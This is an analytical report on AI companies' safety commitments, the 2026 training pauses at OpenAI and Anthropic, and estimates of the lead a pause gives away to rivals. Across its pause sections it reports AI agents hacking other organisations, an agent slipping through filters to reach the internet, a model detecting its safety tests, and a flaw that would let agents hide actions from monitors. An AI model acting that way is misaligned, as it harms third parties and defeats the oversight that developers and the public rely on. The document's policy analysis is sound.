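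Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was influencing discussions inside the companies, and he took it as a good sign that more than half had responded. But *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had also taken part in the previous edition. Participation therefore hasn't grown since then. The index is meant to improve conduct through reputational pressure. In the six months between editions, four companies' grades fell and one company's rose.

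### Cheap promises and costly ones

At first sight, the White House scorecard suggests that companies are more likely to keep promises when doing so is easy and visible. All sixteen had joined an information-sharing forum simply by belonging to a government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government institute direct access to their models. Protecting model weights, which is expensive and invisible to customers, had the worst score.

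But a study based on public documents will give low scores to work that companies do well without disclosing it. The low score for model weights could mean that companies neglected this work or that they kept it private. A fairer test compares promises that outsiders can check equally well.

All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues remark the market clearly rewards. Only five published safety evaluations (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Outsiders can see whether a company has published either kind of report. A company that has already run safety tests can publish the results with little extra work, but they may embarrass it or delay a sale.

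A bounty for reporting flaws only works if people know about it, so a company that doesn't advertise one probably doesn't have one. Half of the companies got no points for this commitment, which suggests that they neglected at least this promise.

The rule has exceptions. Helping citizens to understand AI would be fairly cheap and good publicity, yet no company satisfied the researchers that it had done so, perhaps because nobody knew what the promise required. Labelling AI-generated images takes real technical work, but most of the companies that needed to do it did. Self-interest seems to explain the pattern better than cost or visibility alone. Companies do what helps to sell their products or protects them from blame, and they are slower to share information that could count against them.

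More than half of the signatories to the Seoul commitments published a framework, a visible step that brings some credit. They were much less willing to include a measurable limit or an official who could overrule management, either of which might one day stop a profitable release. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

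### Would they have done the same anyway?

A perfect score would not prove that a code had worked, because the company might have behaved the same way without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether they changed their conduct after signing, because the public evidence isn't enough to tell.

Some of the differences in the scores may reflect how the companies already worked before they signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had at least fifteen months before the scoring, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the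 rest. The forum's technical guidance may have helped its members, or companies that already did more may have been more likely to join.

The best evidence that a code changed something comes from the Seoul deadline. In August 2024, thirteen of the original sixteen companies had no detailed framework. Seven of them had published one by March 2025, if xAI's draft counts, and none of the other six did so in the following nine months. This timing is what one would expect if the deadline mattered. It also suggests that the code influenced companies that were fairly willing and had no effect on the others once the deadline had passed.

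Some companies may instead have written their frameworks with coming EU law in mind. The European Union was then drafting a code of practice under its AI Act, and a draft already asked companies to adopt a similar framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. Even if the Seoul promise did produce seven documents, nobody has shown that it made any company delay, change or cancel a model.

The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent to check, since its first deadline is 31 December. Even after that, outsiders will find the audit results hard to compare because the accord doesn't specify a single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*.

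The AI Safety Index gives researchers a baseline that they lacked in 2023, because its evidence ends almost four months before the accord was signed. It covers five of the six signatories, all except Nvidia, and four companies that didn't sign. If the signatories improve on external audits and the others don't, the accord will be a plausible cause. The comparison will be rough, because all four non-signatories are Chinese or French and are subject to different laws.

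## What AI developers did when they paused, and what rivals did

Nobody has shown that the promises made in Seoul delayed any model. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their training while competitors carried on. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a real test of the competitive-pause problem.

### The policies they started from

Both companies had already allowed for the problem in their safety frameworks. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, the world could end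 up less safe.

The new policy still provides for some delay. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong forum post that imagines a future crisis at the company, quotes the relevant appendix. If Anthropic faces a serious danger, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a lead over its rivals. With a two-month lead, it would have to stop for about two months at most, and with no lead it wouldn't have to stop at all. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy would rarely require a longer delay than that.

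OpenAI's 2025 clause lets it relax its own requirements after a rival's careless release, regardless of who is ahead. Rodriguez sums it up as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Each company had thus reserved the right to do less because of what its competitors did.

The frameworks also focused on the wrong stage. By September, OpenAI had learned that a model could do harm before its release. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that policies of this kind dealt with the release of finished models and not with their development, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026).

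### OpenAI's August pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Separately, early tests suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that right after the attack, the company stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the work item by item and restarted what it judged safe. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, it isolated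 its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI lost time against its rivals on the most advanced part of its programme.

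OpenAI is the only public source for most of this. The company wouldn't say when the slowdown had begun or when it would return to its normal pace, according to *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian-language article in The Insider that relays a Guardian report. The public therefore knows when the largest run restarted but not how long it had been paused.

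OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power it used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a figure that excludes the value of the lost training time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring, which will continue, takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer that monitored everything would have about 17 per cent less computing power for the work itself. A rival that doesn't monitor its models keeps that capacity, so a developer that does can remain at a disadvantage long after a pause ends.

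The pause also didn't settle whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez says the model could tell it was being tested in about half of its safety tests, which makes good behaviour in them hard to interpret. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pause gives a company time to investigate, but under OpenAI's arrangements the company still decides what to do if the results are unclear.

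### September's pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that by 25 September the company had also decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) OpenAI promised not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

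Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. In its own report, OpenAI gives the escape of 20 September as the reason, but the other disclosures must have added to the pressure.

Customers noticed nothing because ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the escape, according to the same report.

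OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The 11 days apparently count from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped one training run. The general halt may have lasted only about six days after the announcement.

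The restart was announced on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. If another developer had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did, it might have stayed idle for those three weeks while OpenAI trained, unless it had inside information. Irving described this difficulty with conditional pauses, and it arose here even though OpenAI had been unusually open about its reasons for stopping.

Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the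 repairs. The review is useful evidence about OpenAI's defences, but it doesn't establish which training runs stopped in September, or for how long.

On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This decision probably helped competitors more than the training pause did, because it withheld a model that customers might well have bought.

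### Anthropic's frozen environments and its January date

In July, Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that the company's model Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) and suspended non-essential training there. The freeze lasted several weeks. Anthropic's public products stayed available.

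The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November had a different cause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a vast amount of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei denied that an incident, or a credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

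Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from training teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training any future model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving the next one.

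UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. But he also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

A six-week pause also loses more progress than it once did. METR, which Anthropic had invited to review internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If the estimate is right, six weeks of lost work in late 2026 corresponds to about twelve weeks of progress at the previous year's pace.

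The public has only Anthropic's word for the original November date, but the new date is easier to check. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to its staff and systems, who should be able to tell whether a large pretraining run has started. The public would benefit only if Anthropic let the evaluators report it.

| Pause | Cause | What stopped | What continued | How long | Evidence outside the company |
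|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks | None published on the pause itself |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same | One very large run | The same | Until 28 August; start unknown | None published |
| Anthropic, summer | Three break-ins during tests | Some training environments | Public products, other training | Several weeks | None published |
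| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for developers | 11 days for one run, perhaps 6 for the rest | An earlier review of its defences |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | The planned October release | Existing models | Indefinite | Anyone could see that the model didn't appear |
| Anthropic, 30 November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research, products | At least six weeks | Embedded evaluators could confirm the start |

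### Forced pauses and chosen ones

In four of the six cases in the table, the developer paused wholly or partly because a model had already got loose. A company in that position has strong reasons to stop, regardless of what its competitors do. It doesn't yet know what went wrong, a second accident would look much worse than the first, and it may have to answer to the victim, regulators and Congress. In terms of the six-developer game, the accident has lowered the payoff from carrying on. These halts show that fear of rivals didn't keep a company from stopping in an emergency, but they are weak evidence about whether it would stop before one.

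OpenAI's summer halts had a mixed cause, because the Hugging Face attack and the worrying test results on Astra came close together. GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case, because OpenAI's researchers found a problem in the model shortly before its planned release, and the company didn't release it. This is very close to what the Seoul commitments were meant to produce, and it is better evidence for internal safety frameworks than either of OpenAI's halts in training. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also taken a misaligned internal model offline to build new safeguards, and Zvi gave it credit for this in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. But in all these cases the danger had appeared in the company's own model, where it was hard to ignore.

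That leaves Anthropic's November delay as the one large example of voluntary restraint, if Amodei's account is accurate. The company had made a shorter delay in February 2025, when its safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He held the model back for nearly a week of tests, which found it less capable than the staff had feared, and later called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Given how hard that week was, the six-week delay in 2026 was a serious concession, though Anthropic did not permanently give up a model in either case.

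Even a company that chooses restraint may be under pressure from its own staff. Researchers had resigned from the safety teams at both OpenAI and Anthropic in protest at the race. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 people who work in AI asked the US government to help slow the technology's advance to a deliberate pace. Press coverage listed by The AI Daily Brief suggests that leading scientists at both companies signed the letter and that both companies endorsed it. The signatories wanted government tools for pacing the whole industry, so a company could endorse the letter without promising to stop alone. That may be why both companies endorsed it so readily. Still, a company whose researchers ask for a slowdown risks losing them if it does nothing.

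### How the rivals responded

Apparently no rival paused because OpenAI did. In August, Meta sped up while OpenAI slowed down, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Google released Gemini 4 models in October and November, soon after OpenAI's second pause.

Nothing published about the autumn releases establishes that Google took advantage of that halt by bringing a release forward or courting OpenAI's customers. Google could not have planned and trained a new model in response, because that takes many months and nobody can do it in 11 days. The releases do show that OpenAI's example did not interrupt Google's schedule.

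Google and Meta couldn't easily treat the danger as OpenAI's alone, because they had also had accidents. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test, and Google admitted on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

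That essay, published on 12 September, received a faster response than any of the pauses. Amodei committed Anthropic, whatever the others did, to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) reports that Altman promised shortly afterwards that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" without elaborating. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported a slower pace, provided that the mechanism was not controlled by a handful of organisations.

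A day before the essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI had also asked legislators whether such a pause would break antitrust law, according to a Wired report cited by Infobae. On 14 September Altman wrote that the companies needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to start earning the public's trust. He added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that no competitive pressure among American companies could justify recklessness. Eleven days later OpenAI announced its second halt, without asking any other company to stop first.

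By late November OpenAI sounded less willing to act alone. Hours after Amodei's second essay, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that each developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a new capability threshold. They also said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They believed shared standards would keep the more careful developers from falling behind, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

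OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay with a proposal, not a delay of its own. It will publish something of commercial value, its models' progress in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), to give developers a common yardstick. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code, and that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Like the codes OpenAI had already signed, the proposal names nobody to check whether developers respect the limits and sets no consequence if they don't.

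### Did a pause cost customers, money or rank?

OpenAI's claim of a "real competitive cost" deserves some weight because the company knows its own plans, but a company that wants its rivals to accept common rules would also be expected to say this. Brockman gave a more concrete example when he said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Competitors didn't have to interrupt their product work in this way.

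However, the losses are hard to find in customer demand or revenue. About a week after Astra came out, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for the model was straining its computing capacity. The August pause had evidently not left it short of customers. Anthropic froze part of its training the same summer. In mid-August it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*.

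Neither fact is strong evidence. Customers in August were paying for models the companies had trained months earlier, so a delay in training would reduce revenue only later, once a better model was late. A company that turns subscribers away for lack of chips also can't easily tell how many others it lost to a rival.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day it announced its delay. In the LessWrong scenario, a pause cost Anthropic perhaps $2 billion of its valuation every day. But that pause followed alarming evidence about a model, whereas the real one was voluntary and had a planned end, which should frighten investors much less. Anthropic had also been on the stock market for only eleven days, and a single day's movement in a new share can have many causes. The rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it makes it unlikely that most of them expected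 it to do the company serious damage.

The events of 2026 were a mild test of the competitive-pause problem. The stoppages with known dates lasted days or weeks, the companies kept selling, and both main rivals interrupted their work in the same summer, so neither had to compete with a rival that kept working throughout. The year gives some support to half of Irving's argument for a reversible pause. A developer can stop part of its training, keep its people and machines, and start again with more customers than it can serve. Nothing that year supported the other half of the argument, that other developers would follow its example and stop.

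### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei (2026) has a more hopeful theory of how one company's restraint affects the others. In a "race to the top", a developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces push competitors to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he relies mainly on his experience with recruits. When they choose Anthropic, the companies they turned down hear why. He sees a similar effect at times among customers and in the media. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to act on its mission.

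The embedded evaluators are his best example from 2026. Anthropic went first, without conditions, and its closest rival promised within hours to match it. But that speed is also evidence against his explanation, because recruits need weeks to choose an employer and tell the others why. Altman was more likely responding to the summer's accidents, the resignations and the attention that Amodei's essay attracted. A company that copies a rival for the sake of its reputation is still copying, but it may stop when the attention fades.

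The two companies have also delivered less than they promised. Zvi called the commitment excellent but wrote that it had not entirely held up in practice. Both companies let evaluators in, but neither gives them an employee's full access, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect and finds such openness expensive and annoying. If he is right, the practice spread in a weaker form.

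Zvi's deeper objection is that Anthropic can't influence its rivals to be safer without also encouraging them to build more powerful AI, because its influence depends on building frontier models, which give other developers a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that it works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi replies that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to be first. He also thinks the standard Anthropic calls the top is still woefully inadequate, so the industry would be unsafe even if others matched it.

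Their disagreement depends on how much Anthropic's competition speeds up the other developers and how much its example improves their conduct. Nobody has measured either effect, but there is some recent evidence of both. Embedded evaluators spread to a second company in the same autumn that METR found Anthropic advancing at twice its earlier speed.

Weaker practices can spread too. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the option to relax its requirements. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause about ten months later, and the AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such promises. There is no evidence that any of them copied another, but there is none for most of the good practices either. Competitive pressure would explain the retreat without any copying, since it affects all of them at once.

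The November delay is a harder test of the race to the top than the evaluators are, because matching it would significantly slow a rival's progress. If the race extends to restraint of this kind, another developer should at some point postpone a large training run without an accident forcing it to. Amodei doesn't rely on that happening. In the same essay, he asks for legislation and calls the delay and the other measures first steps towards following it voluntarily.

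## Estimates of how much ground a pause gives away

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The ground this gives away depends on how far ahead the company was and how fast its rivals move in the meantime. Researchers often measure the gap between developers, but nobody has yet seen every leading developer stop at once, so how fast the followers would then move is largely guesswork.

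### How far apart developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Comparing the dates on which two developers reached the same score gives the lag between them. OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, scores about 143. Alibaba passed that score with a Qwen3 model on 25 July 2025, just over seven months later. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

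Leading American developers are closer together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 on its release in late November 2025, matching the score OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached three and a half months earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days before the Anthropic model, scored 154. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gap also represents about three and a half months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so Anthropic may have been closer to Google than that.

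Dario Amodei's figures are similar. In a passage reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he writes that American developers are usually no more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. Since that range is a usual upper limit, it is consistent with an average lead of seven months.

Other researchers compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Most Chinese developers release their best models as open weights, so the comparison also partly measures the Chinese lag. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate of its own. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reports. The two organisations disagree about whether the gap is growing.

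### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement arises because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI's four-month gap for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. If a leader gains 8 points with one new model, a follower that had just matched the old model falls 8 points behind, even though the leader's own best model was no better a day earlier.

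Estimates also depend on which gap the researcher measures. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). A company deciding whether to pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, but published figures are usually backward-looking because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

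Estimates also vary by test. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, claims that its model is comparable to the best American ones, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind in hacking ability, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). However, a percentage lead on a test doesn't translate directly into months.

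Epoch AI dates a model from its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before that, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead for this reason, though this is its author's personal estimate.

### What followers gain from the leaders

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than you would expect from their supply of chips. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates from the past relation between computing power and ability that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind, but the measured gap is only about half that.

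IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than learning by trial and error, which American developers have to do because they have no better model to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

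IFP estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 months for Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. The two figures are consistent if a sixteenfold chip advantage is worth 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

Distillation is one form of fast-following, which means advancing more cheaply by learning from those ahead. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind others. A follower can use methods that the leaders have proved and skip the failed experiments. It can wait a few months and buy the same training data or practice environments for much less. It can also read research posts, pick up gossip or steal secrets. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that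 once one Chinese developer has copied an American model, others can copy its version.

ChinaTalk adds the time China gains from fast-following to the measured lag, and concludes that Chinese developers would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though the Hindustan Times article that quotes him starts from a gap of three to six months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an earlier post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. IFP's figures imply about 11 months.

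These estimates agree more closely on the proportion than on the number of months, and they rest on little direct evidence. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments because better data are scarce. Some of the gains IFP credits to distillation could instead come from Chinese developers' skill at getting more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this because developers with more chips can run more experiments and should find more of these efficiency improvements.

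Copying also has limits. Epoch AI notes that even a follower that instantly understood a new method might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They evidently do a good deal of research of their own, and they could continue it during an American pause.

### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

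ChinaTalk applies its estimates to two kinds of slowdown across the American industry. In the first, developers face limits on their inputs or methods, such as how much computing power they can use or how far they can automate AI research. Each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a large cut in computing power shortens the lead by less than one might expect. On IFP's figures, American developers would lose a little over a month of their lead if they gave up a quarter of their computing power, and 3.25 months if they gave up half. They would have to give up three-quarters to lose all 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a sizeable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

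That calculation works only for limits on computing power. A limit on automated research could give away more ground or less, and past data are little help in estimating how much because the practice is so new.

In the other scenario, developers build as fast as before but test finished models for longer before releasing them. Suppose that fast-following is worth six months and American developers delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap would probably last and might widen. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic began something similar in November, when it put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse. But delaying releases does nothing about accidents during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

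ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and that the United States could therefore regulate its developers without waiting for an agreement with China. It does not claim that this would be without drawbacks, and neither of its scenarios is a complete halt. It also cautions that nobody knows exactly what form a slowdown would take.

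The argument that an American pause would also slow Chinese developers depends on their continuing to copy American models, which American companies are trying to stop. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, Chinese developers should fall further behind, but an American pause would no longer slow them much, because they would already be working without American models. Adding the full slowdown from a pause to this larger lead would therefore count the same months twice.

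The safeguards may not last, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and when a model writes software, its steps remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden.

There are early signs that followers slow down when they lose access. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

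An American rule restricting that computing power took effect on 19 November, so the two causes are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect updates to existing models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Losing rented chips does more harm to the large training runs behind flagship models.

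### The view that China would simply catch up

Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, puts the American lead at six to nine months and says "every month counts". Amodei wants a slower pace but accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. He thinks Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead if democracies went beyond that limit.

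Supporters of this view have a good answer to ChinaTalk, at least for short pauses. On the day American developers stop, Chinese developers are still about half a year behind, so they have half a year's worth of better models to learn from. A pause of a few weeks may not slow them at all. They would run short of models to copy only as they drew close to the leaders. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat towing them, but China could still get much closer to the American developers while they are stopped.

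Some Chinese companies may also depend less on copying. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation, although he acknowledged this was causing it to fall behind. The blog Interconnected argues that large Chinese technology companies need distillation much less than start-ups do because they have more data of their own. Yet Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has found, with more than 151 million messages in three months, to Alibaba.

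Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks much of the fear of falling behind China comes from Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer, which lets supporters of the race describe any lead as too small to risk.

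### A pause of six weeks

Suppose that American developers lead Chinese ones by 6.5 months and all of them stop for 1.5 months. If the Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead falls to 5 months. If a lack of new models to copy slows them to half pace, they make only 0.75 months of progress, and the lead falls to 5.75. Half pace is an illustrative assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure. The same subtraction works for longer pauses:

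| Length of pause | Lead left if followers keep their pace | Lead left if followers move at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 5 months | 5.75 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | None: 5.5 months behind | 0.5 months |

The two assumptions give estimates only about three weeks apart for a six-week pause, but they imply different leaders at the end of a year-long one. ChinaTalk's argument therefore matters most for long slowdowns, when followers would also be most likely to run out of models to copy.

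A developer that stops alone has a different problem, because its closest American rival can catch up. The rival has plenty of chips and does its own research, so there is little reason to expect it to slow down. If the developer is 1.5 months ahead, a 1.5-month pause uses up its whole lead. If it is 3.5 months ahead, it keeps 2 months. Amodei therefore has reason to call Anthropic's delay of six weeks, or about 1.5 months, "very substantial".

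If the developer that pauses was not the leader, the American lead over China need not shrink, because other American developers continue to extend it. The developer that paused still falls 1.5 months further behind them. For a single company considering a short pause, American rivals are therefore a bigger threat than Chinese ones. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see the situation in much the same way, as a prisoner's dilemma.

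Amodei claimed in September that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. The example supports him on commercial advantage, provided all the leading American developers take part. He is too optimistic about the lead over China, which shrinks in both columns of the table, though a short pause uses up only a small part of it.

### What the estimates leave out

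These estimates don't account for theft. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model would wipe out most of a 6.5-month lead at once. Time spent protecting weights, one of Anthropic's reasons for its delay, may therefore save more of the lead than it gives up. On these figures, a six-week pause across the industry that shortened the lead by 1.5 months would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about 23 percentage points or more.

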